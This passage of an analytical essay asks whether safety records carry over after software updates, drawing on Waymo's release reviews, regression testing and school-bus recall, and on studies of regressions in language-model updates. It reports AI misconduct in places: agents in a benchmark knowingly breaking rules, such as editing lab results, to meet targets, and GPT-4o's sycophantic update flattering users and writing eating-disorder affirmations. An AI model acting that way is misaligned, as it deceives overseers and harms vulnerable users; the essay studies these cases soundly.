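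Waymo seems to agree with much of this. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (2023), the company's own crash study, says that when Waymo is considering an update, it can use only prospective methods, which predict how the software will perform. Waymo describes its published crash data as "retrospective validation" and says that it judges readiness through its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Trent Victor, its director of safety research, told Zipper that every major update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review. So the company and its critics disagree more about how far outsiders should trust the tests than about what old miles prove.

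### The reply from similarity

Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, replied in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* (2017) that each revision is very similar to the one before it, so testing of the earlier version matters. He admitted that no fixed version would drive hundreds of millions of miles until fleets became massive, and no version of Waymo's software has done so yet.

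Templeton also thinks that critics ask for the wrong proof. Society licenses teenagers after a basic test, presuming that they will drive like other teenagers, and takes the licence away if they turn out to be much worse. He would similarly presume that a new version is acceptable after thorough testing, and withdraw it if incidents suggest otherwise. This works well for crashes that happen every week but badly for deaths, because someone has to die before the problem is revealed. Unlike a teenager, a new version can also repeat its mistakes in thousands of cars at once.

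His argument also depends heavily on its premise, since Littlewood and Strigini saw no convincing way to measure the similarity of software. But anyone who holds the strict view has to explain why large changes in safety are not more common, if any edit could produce one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, accept that after a small change, the old experience is no longer a sample from the same process. They still think it "too Draconian" to throw the experience out, as the safety standard IEC 61508 requires unless the system and its conditions of use are identical. They write that small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old evidence remains relevant, "but a little less so". They think the hard part is working out how much less.

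One of Koopman's own arguments partly supports this reply. Koopman, Kane and Black think that a driverless car may face an almost endless number of unusual situations, each very rare, so that fixing even many of them barely improves safety. If they are right, a typical fix also barely changes the overall failure rate, and the old rate is a decent first guess for the new one unless the fix breaks something else. We can learn how often that happens only from the history of real updates.

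### Worthless, worth less, or unknown

People who say that an update resets the record may mean that the old evidence no longer counts, that it counts for less, or that nobody knows how much it counts. These claims have different consequences, and the arguments above don't support them equally.

Les Chambers, a systems engineer, comes closest to saying that the evidence is worthless. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contribution to the same mailing list, he writes that changing a line of code or a parameter in a neural network invalidates any safety claim that relies on operating hours. Taken literally, this would help bad operators as much as it hurts good ones. The operator of a fleet with 20 serious crashes could change one line of code and truthfully say that there was no evidence against its current software. Nobody would accept that, because people expect the next version to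 resemble the last.

For Waymo, at least, the older safety record has been a reasonably good guide to how newer versions perform. Atlanta is one of its newer cities, so only fairly recent versions have driven there. Over more than 5.4 million miles in the city, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A prediction of about 80%, based on the older record from other cities, would have been close. That should not have been possible if the old miles were worthless, although one success over a few million miles is little evidence about severe crashes.

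Koopman's usual wording fits the claim that the worth of the old miles is unknown after an update. In December 2025, Koopman (2025) wrote on the same list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that every software update "potentially invalidates previous experience". The arguments from reacting traffic and unreadable changes support this claim well, because they show that nobody can tell from the old miles alone whether a particular update was harmless. An assessor with no other evidence should therefore give the new version no credit for those miles, just as if they were worthless. But if the developer also provides good test results, the old miles can become usable again, which would be impossible if they had no value.

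The claim that old evidence is worth less after an update is about updates in general. If most updates change the failure rate only a little, old miles are informative on average, even though an assessor can't tell in advance which update will be the exception. This is compatible with the claim that the value of old evidence after a particular update is unknown. I expect most engineers on both sides would accept both claims if they saw them together.

 

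How much it matters that the old record is discounted depends on the claim. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is so far below the human benchmark that a new version would have to be more than five times worse than the average of its predecessors to lose its advantage over human drivers. An assessor can defend the claim that it is not that much worse with fairly ordinary tests. The claim that the new version is as good as the old one has no such margin, so even a small doubt about the update matters.

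An old record can also expose an exaggerated claim. If the record can't support the claim even on the most generous reading, arguing about how much to discount the record is pointless. In an earlier message in the exchange that Chambers joined, Strigini agrees that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but finds it useful to ask what would follow if it were right. Even if one version had driven all of Waymo's miles, the total would fall just short of the 275 million miles without a death needed to support a claim about deaths. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either.

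### Patches, retrained models and new generations

The reason for connecting old miles to a new version can depend on the kind of update, and Salako and colleagues give several examples that help distinguish the kinds.

Patching hand-written code removes a known defect and leaves the rest of the program as it was. Reviewers can read the change and trace what it affects. According to Salako and colleagues, their confidence that the patch made nothing worse should depend on how often similar fixes have reduced reliability in similar circumstances.

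Adding an independent safety check is an even better case. If the check can only prevent failures, the new version fails only in situations where the old one also failed. The assessor then needs to consider only whether the check might cause new problems, for example by braking hard in front of another car. This reasoning requires the driver to stay the same, and Terrosi and colleagues' experiment shows why it fails if the developer retrains the driver in the same release.

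Retraining differs in kind from a patch because it gives reviewers no readable change to inspect. They can only compare how the two versions behave in the situations someone thought to test. A light retraining may well alter behaviour less than a careless patch does, but that is harder to confirm. A change to a chatbot's system prompt falls between the two. Anyone at the company can read the new sentence, but they can't tell from reading it how the model will apply it across millions of conversations.

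A new generation may share little with its predecessor except its makers. Salako and colleagues consider a replacement built to the same specification by better methods. They note that people expect it to be better because such methods usually produce better systems, but this one could be unusually poor, or the old one unusually good. New sensors also make old recordings difficult to replay, because the recordings no longer match what the car's sensors would record.

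Product names are a bad guide to how much a system has changed. Waymo's fifth and sixth generations had enough in common to need the same recall over standing water, while a chatbot can keep its name when all its weights change. Koopman, Kane and Black's condition, whether a change can affect safety-relevant behaviour, is a better guide. Retraining a model nearly always meets that condition, and the developer then has to show by testing that the effect was not harmful.

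## How often do updates break what used to work?

Nobody publishes a history of updates and their effects on safety, so estimates of how often updates do harm have to come from experiments and a few well-documented cases. Most of the experiments test the old and new versions of a model on the same questions. A question that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip.

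Flips in both directions can nearly cancel out in an average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips for several updates of small language models that anyone can download. On 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 came out like this:

| | Qwen3 right | Qwen3 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
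| Qwen2.5 right | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| Qwen2.5 wrong | about 428 | about 1,327 | 1,755 |
| Total | about 1,308 | about 1,692 | 3,000 |

Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, or about 63 questions. The new model correctly answered about 428 questions that the old model had gotten wrong, but got 365 wrong that the old model had gotten right. Sheng and Lu report these losses as 29% of the old model's right answers. Most earlier studies report losses as a share of all questions, which here is 12%.

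Many of these flips were probably questions that the old model had guessed correctly and the new one didn't. Neither model got half the questions right, and the flips were concentrated among the old model's low-confidence answers. On a test of school mathematics, Qwen2.5 got about nine in ten questions right, and the same update turned only 31 of its 1,196 right answers into wrong ones. But more than a third of Qwen3's mistakes on that test were on questions Qwen2.5 had got right. A list of Qwen2.5's failures would have been a poor guide to where Qwen3 fails, although Qwen3 fails less often.

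### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Image-recognition researchers count negative flips, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of one neural network that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy was right on half of those, replacing one with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of images without changing the accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused negative flips on 3% of images.

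Yan and colleagues also reduced the flips by penalising the new network during training for departing from the old network's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old network got right. For a smaller network that they trained twice, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and barely changed the error rate. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut the flip rate further, to 1.7%, but the combination was about 16 times as large.

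Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple (2024) then tried something similar on language models in *MUSCLE*. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 to choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Accuracy was 72.7% for Llama 1 and 72.9% for Llama 2, but 10.3% of all cases flipped from right to wrong. They trained a small add-on for Llama 2 that learned from the fine-tuned Llama 1 wherever its own prediction was wrong and from the fine-tuned Llama 2 everywhere else. Flips from right to wrong fell to 6.1% of cases, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. The method did little for updates that brought a big gain in accuracy, and for one of those it made the flips slightly more common.

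How well a safety record holds up after an update depends partly on whether people use it as an overall rate or as a guarantee about particular situations. In Yan and colleagues' twin networks, one network's accuracy perfectly predicts the other's, but not which images the other will get wrong. By the same reasoning, a car's low rate of injury crashes per million miles may be a better guide after an update than its 10,000 trouble-free trips through one junction. The distinction helps less with very rare failures, because one new kind of failure could account for most of the overall rate.

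### Lost ability or changed format?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of a model getting worse, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

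The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that much of the drop came from a change in how the model answered. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test tried to run them as part of the program. The prime-number test contained only primes. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither score is good evidence of whether the model could tell primes from other numbers. The study showed that the model's behaviour had changed a great deal between the two versions, but not that its ability had changed.

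A change of format can still break things, because if a company's software reads the model's answers automatically, an answer it can't read is as useless as a wrong one. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) separated changes in format from changes in correctness for three recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. When they shuffled the version labels to see how many such changes chance alone would produce, they found practically none.

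| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
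| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher average on all three tests but got reliably worse on at least 5% of questions. The 3.9-point fall in following instructions was almost entirely due to format, since it shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu used a more lenient scoring rule. Format did not explain the fall in mathematics.

These percentages are probably higher than ordinary users would experience, because Xu and Wu deliberately picked tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and left out several on which the answers hardly varied. Their repeated runs also cast doubt on studies that try each question only once. A single try per question would have found 175 flips from right to wrong across their comparisons, but only 87 of those were reliable regressions, and it would have missed more than half of the 202 reliable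 regressions that occurred.

The amount that breaks also depends on the size of the update. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage answers a search query and compared the grades with human ones. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of the grades from right to wrong. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% from right to wrong, which was nearly half of the grades the older model had got right. A more structured prompt reduced the second figure to 11.5%, so some of the new errors came from using a prompt that suited the old model better.

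That result applies directly to deployment evidence because developers often use one model to grade another's conversations. If the developer updates the grader, the measured failure rate can jump even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

### Do newer models misbehave less?

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to unsafe behaviour than wrong answers to exam questions. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which they have since extended to 2026 models, they gave AI agents 40 simulated work assignments in which breaking a rule is the easy way to hit a target. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and it can edit the laboratory results. A panel of four AI judges decided whether the agent had knowingly broken a rule.

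One study compared nine models with their predecessors from 2025. The misconduct rate rose in four families and fell in five. It went from 40% for Grok 4.1 to 63% for Grok 4.20, and from 6% for GPT-5.1 to 21% for GPT-5.5. Those were the only two changes in rate too large to attribute to chance, although the average severity of the misconduct clearly fell in three other families. The scenarios are artificial, so the results don't show how often agents misbehave in real offices. The GPT comparison also skips versions, so it can't show which update caused the increase.

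Skipping versions can hide a bad one. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tested whether AI-written code that works is also secure. On one of its two measures, the gap between working and secure code widened midway through the series for models from three Chinese developers, then narrowed by the newest version. Anyone who compared only the first and last models would have seen steady progress.

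Whether an update makes a model safer or less safe can also depend on the type of failure. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave in to harmful prompts somewhat more often than older ones, while two other families improved. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that violations fell steadily with newer GPT and Claude releases, and less steadily with newer Gemini and Qwen releases. The two studies tested different kinds of harm, so both can be right.

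Some updates bring large improvements. In the study by Li and colleagues, judges scored the severity of each run from 0 to 5, and the average fell from 1.96 for GLM-4.6 to 0.92 for GLM-5.1. Anyone who judged the new model by the old one's average would have overestimated its severity more than twofold. The share of runs with deliberate misconduct fell much less, from 30% to 25%, and that drop could be chance.

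### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed the company's tests but turned out to be an embarrassment. It combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

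OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. People sometimes reward agreement, so their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model also did well in offline tests, which use prepared questions instead of live users. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the impressions of a few testers.

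The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

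A bigger trial would hardly have helped. Even a small group of users would have met the fault many times, but the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery may well have raised that score. More users would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. OpenAI couldn't have predicted the fault from a year of earlier GPT-4o conversations either, because none of them came from a model trained with this mix of rewards.

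OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. That should catch the same fault next time. The company also wrote that its tests won't catch everything, which seems right, since someone has to think of a fault before writing a test for it.

### Waymo and the school buses

OpenAI could undo its mistake by restoring the old version, but Waymo had to fix its problem with a new one, and it has been hard to judge how well that fix worked.

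American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one. Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. In its recall report, Waymo linked the fault to a software release of 20 August, which had reached most of the fleet about a week before the Atlanta incident.

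The update may have introduced the fault, or earlier versions may have had it without anyone noticing, because schools had been closed for the summer and the cars had met very few school buses. The timing fits both explanations equally well. Waymo hasn't published how often earlier versions handled school buses correctly, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Most of the known incidents happened in Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. The school district had documented 19 by the time it wrote to NHTSA. Five of them came after Waymo reassured the district about software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The repair reached every affected car on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports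 that Waymo said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

Two weeks later, on 1 December, Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the district again asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and that Waymo refused. On 10 December, Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, for the software it had already replaced. By mid-January the district's count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

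Waymo's cars illegally passed buses 14 times in about the first eleven weeks of the school year, before the letter, and 10 times in the ten weeks after it, though schools were closed for part of that time. This rough comparison gives no sign of a large improvement, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many buses the cars met in either period.

Changes to the driving software could not have fully removed the cause of at least one of the later incidents. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes that incident, on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with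 active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers commit the vast majority of the district's thousands of stop-arm violations. Waymo's 24 are a small share of that total, but the comparison means little without knowing how often each kind of driver met a bus.

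In February, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company had addressed the problem with a software release. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), she added that the patch was not a total fix, because every situation involving a bus is different. This claim is more modest than the one in December and more believable, since the recall named one defect and fixing it did not remove the other ways the software could misread a bus.

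In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair, according to Coglianese's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The long period since the repair and the growth of the fleet may partly explain this, and the public filing doesn't give the total. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If so, a later change may have fixed what the November one did not, and the months without a citation are the kind of evidence that Littlewood and Strigini asked for.

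### The missing count

None of this evidence shows what share of updates make a system less safe. An update that changes nothing important gets no article, recall or apology, so a reader who knows only the GPT-4o and school-bus cases will probably overestimate how common harmful updates are.

Unnoticed failures have the opposite effect. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that companies building on someone else's model may not learn of a regression until users complain. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications whose developers had to switch models, often because the old one had shut down. In about 8% of the genuine switches, the application had been failing silently. One program for identifying animals' breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The fault was in how the program handled a missing model, but users would not have seen an error message.

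OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew, was one of them, the withdrawal rate was one in five. This is the closest thing to a rate for a single product, but it is almost uninformative because its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 72%. It also excludes any harmful update that stayed in service.

Recalls don't show how often updates cause harm, because the fault may be years older than the release that exposed it. Li and colleagues' nine pairs of models are a fairer sample, since the researchers didn't choose them for having gone wrong. Misconduct clearly rose in two of the nine pairs, but that result covers only one kind of misconduct in invented scenarios. Salako and colleagues base confidence in a fix on how often similar fixes have done harm, but assessors have no published figure for this.

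Waymo and OpenAI could partly calculate how often updates break what used to work, because they know when each version went out and what users or cars did before and after. For common failures, such as hard braking or wrong answers, they could publish the share of updates that made things worse. They couldn't calculate this for deaths and other very rare harms, even with perfect records, because no version stays in service long enough to measure a change in how often they happen.

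## What do regression tests of driving software establish?

Some updates break things that used to work, so a developer that wants credit for miles driven on earlier versions has to show that the latest update didn't. For driving software, the developer usually argues that the old version had a good record and that the new version passes the tests the old one passed, plus some new ones. The developer then installs the new version in part of the fleet, sees no rise in problems and installs it everywhere. It concludes that the old record still describes the fleet.

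A good safety record, like the figure in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), usually combines data from more than one software version. The rest of the argument that the record still counts after an update depends on the regression tests and the rollout.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* names three things that lead to a review: a safety-relevant software update, an expansion into a new area and a new vehicle platform. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the review itself, which has twelve criteria:

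| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its test |
| Collision avoidance testing | Evasive action when another road user causes a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, against human drivers |
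| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Obedience to traffic law, in tests and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could injure someone badly |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
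| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the cars in service, with the power to suspend them |

Waymo employees carry out every step of its release review. Each testing method has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. A separate team documents and challenges the process in the safety case.

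No criterion formally outranks the others, though Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has been enough to block or restrict a deployment. They leave out the numerical targets because they think industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Without those targets, an outsider can't tell how well a release has to do on the criteria Waymo has published.

When the board approves a release, it decides which operating conditions the release may handle, such as denser fog, and how quickly it spreads through the fleet. It also sets the maximum mileage and divides it among cities. A mileage cap limits how much harm a bad release can do before someone notices, but it doesn't make the software safer.

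Waymo uses old driving data as test material and a baseline when it reviews a new release, and doesn't simply credit the release with the old miles. It combines tests of the new release with data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". To predict the crash rate, it uses collisions and near-collisions from testing and past service, along with simulations of what could have happened. It then compares the predicted rate with those of human drivers and earlier releases.

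Someone still has to judge which old data remain relevant, and that judgement comes close to assuming what the continuity argument is meant to prove. Favarò and colleagues accept that relevance depends on how much has changed, and that confidence in the prediction varies with the kind of data behind it. Their position is more careful than Templeton's general presumption that successive versions are similar, but the public can't check the judgement for any particular release.

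Other developers have documented parts of their approach. Favarò and colleagues mention that Aurora has published the structure of its safety case and that Gatik has published a framework for assessing safety cases.

### Thirteen thousand emergencies

Waymo's collision avoidance test is an example of a fixed test set. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that Waymo used before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. That version had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with another vehicle. In each one, somebody else does something surprising, such as running a red light or stepping out from behind a parked van, and the car has to react.

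Most of the scenarios began on a closed track, where Waymo staged the event and recorded the sensor data. Engineers can then run new software on the recording, and can move the other vehicles or change their speeds to make a crash more likely. For events too dangerous or awkward to stage, they simulate the sensor data as well. The whole evaluation takes several weeks for each candidate release.

The comparison driver is a computer model of a sober person who is watching the conflict, which is a demanding standard. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, putting the model in the role of the driver who had to respond prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. The simulation also tests braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best result, an advantage no human driver has. Waymo divides the scenarios into 35 groups, and the car must do at least as well as the model in each group on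 both collisions and serious injuries, so a release can't offset more collisions with cyclists by having fewer with vans.

The pass mark weakens the continuity argument because Waymo compares the car with a model of a human driver, not with the previous release. A release can therefore be worse than its predecessor and still pass. If the old version beat the model by a wide margin and the new one beats it narrowly, both pass, but the old crash rate no longer applies.

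Waymo also compares releases, and Kusano and colleagues give an example where the results were hard to interpret. In one group of simulated tests, where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, the new release had more collisions than the old one. The old release braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behavior more cautious, the group still met the pass mark, and the company ran no further tests.

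That may well have been the right decision, but harder braking also gives the driver behind less time to react. The test doesn't count impacts to the rear of the car or estimate the risk that a vehicle outside the original conflict will then run into it. Rear-end crashes are also where Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest. Waymo's separate prediction of crash rates might reveal the problem, which is a good reason to have more than one criterion.

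Random variation between test runs can also hide small regressions. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, the collision score for a group of scenarios usually moved by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so five or six extra collisions could appear without any change to the software. Large regressions should still be easy to see.

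### Known failures and new ones

A fixed set of test scenarios allows a fair comparison between releases because both face the same situations. Kusano and colleagues point out that methods which search for new weaknesses in each version make such comparisons harder. However, a fixed set contains only situations that someone has already thought of or encountered.

Waymo measured that gap by reviewing 419 simulated collisions that followed a test driver taking over from the software, all in conflicts that someone else had started. The existing scenarios didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a new way. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps, which improved the test for the next release. But since the original set missed a quarter of the conflicts Waymo's test cars ran into, it was presumably also missing some that they hadn't met yet.

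Engineers may also tune the software to the test, even without intending to cheat. Waymo can use the same scenarios to try out individual code changes before it chooses a release candidate. Engineers will try to fix the failures they see and will tend to keep changes that raise the score. After many rounds, the software may do better on these 13,000 scenarios than on similar new ones. Keeping some scenarios hidden until the final decision would help, though engineers would learn a little about the hidden scenarios each time they used them.

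Another remedy is to vary each known failure. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose changes to the weather, routes and road users around a recorded failure, while fixed rules preserve the conflict that caused it. New software then has to handle that conflict in varied conditions, not just in the original recording. They say it is still difficult to turn one failure into reusable tests.

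After trouble with freeway work zones, Waymo paused freeway trips for two months, updated its scene recognition and routing, and resumed the trips in July 2026, according to KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). It presumably tested the fix on closures like the earlier ones, but that testing didn't prevent the November incident.

Regression tests also have to cover a growing set of situations. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Passing all the old cases is little evidence of how the software will drive on streets that none of those cases came from.

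### From passing tests to a crash rate

Even an excellent set of scenarios doesn't produce a failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall chance of failure as a sum over types of scenario:

θ = θ₁ × Op₁ + θ₂ × Op₂ + … + θₙ × Opₙ

Here θ₁ is the chance that the car fails in a scenario of type 1, and Op₁ is the share of real driving that such scenarios make up. Testers can estimate the chance of failure for each type, but they also need each type's share of real driving. Waymo's collision avoidance scenarios aren't weighted by that share, and Kusano and colleagues say the test isn't meant to estimate a crash rate.

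An update can improve a car's test results and still make it crash more often. Suppose people jump out of delivery trucks in front of the car once in 10 million miles, and the update cuts the chance of hitting them from 10% to 1%. Suppose also that other cars cut in sharply once in 1,000 miles, and the update raises the chance of a crash each time from 0.010% to 0.012%. The first change prevents 0.009 crashes per million miles, and the second adds 0.02. The tests would show a big improvement with the trucks but almost certainly no change with the cut-ins, because a few hundred scenarios are far too few to reveal a failure that happens about once in 10,000 cut-ins.

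Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults barely improves reliability. Ordinary driving tends to expose the faults that matter most because they cause failures most often.

Whether scenario tests or random samples of real driving are better at finding a fault depends on how common the fault's scenario is. Suppose a fault can appear in only one of 35 scenario types, and testers divide their tests equally among them. If that type makes up a thousandth of real driving, the scenario tests will include it about 29 times as often as the same number of situations chosen at random from the road. If it makes up half of real driving, the random sample will include it about 17 times as often as the scenario tests. Scenario tests are therefore good at finding rare,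 foreseeable dangers but poor at confirming that common situations haven't become slightly worse.

### Does the simulator match the road?

Almost all of this testing happens in simulation, so the results also depend on the simulator. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), an early account of the company's methods, describes a "virtuous cycle" in which road driving validates the simulator and the simulator speeds up development. The cycle is sensible, but it doesn't resolve Mobileye's objection, because the road driving is done by existing versions of the software.

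Waymo also checks the simulator on a test track. Each time it starts a driverless service, it stages about 70 of the scenarios with the same software that it ran in simulation. The simulation has to predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track, so that any error is on the cautious side. The track tests use soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. They are a good check on perception and braking, but they don't test how the car responds to a person who hesitates or waves it through.

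Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check and illustrate it with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points. The calculation gives 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%, still short of 95%. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios.

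The tester then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulated rate. The 500 road scenarios are still compatible with a real rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and more simulation can't narrow that range.

The method works with near misses because they are common. A small road sample would usually contain no crashes, and a simulator that also produced none would appear to match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the simulator and the road may have equal failure rates but quite different failures. They think confidence in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physics and of its development.

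### What kind of failure was it?

The level of detail in the road data also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let the car continue or step in. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. They compare an assessor who knows which kind of failure happened with one who knows only that there was a failure. Both assessors use conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence compatible with the few beliefs they can defend.

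The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs, but after a single failure it can make an enormous difference. In the paper's example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who doesn't know the mistake's type needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence, while one who knows it needs about 10 trillion. With slightly weaker prior beliefs, the confidence of the assessor who knows the type never recovers.

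Knowing that a failure was a missed danger can make an assessor much less confident in a monitor. A good monitor might be good because it almost never misses a danger. If so, one missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure can't draw that conclusion, so an analysis that was meant to be cautious ends up too optimistic.

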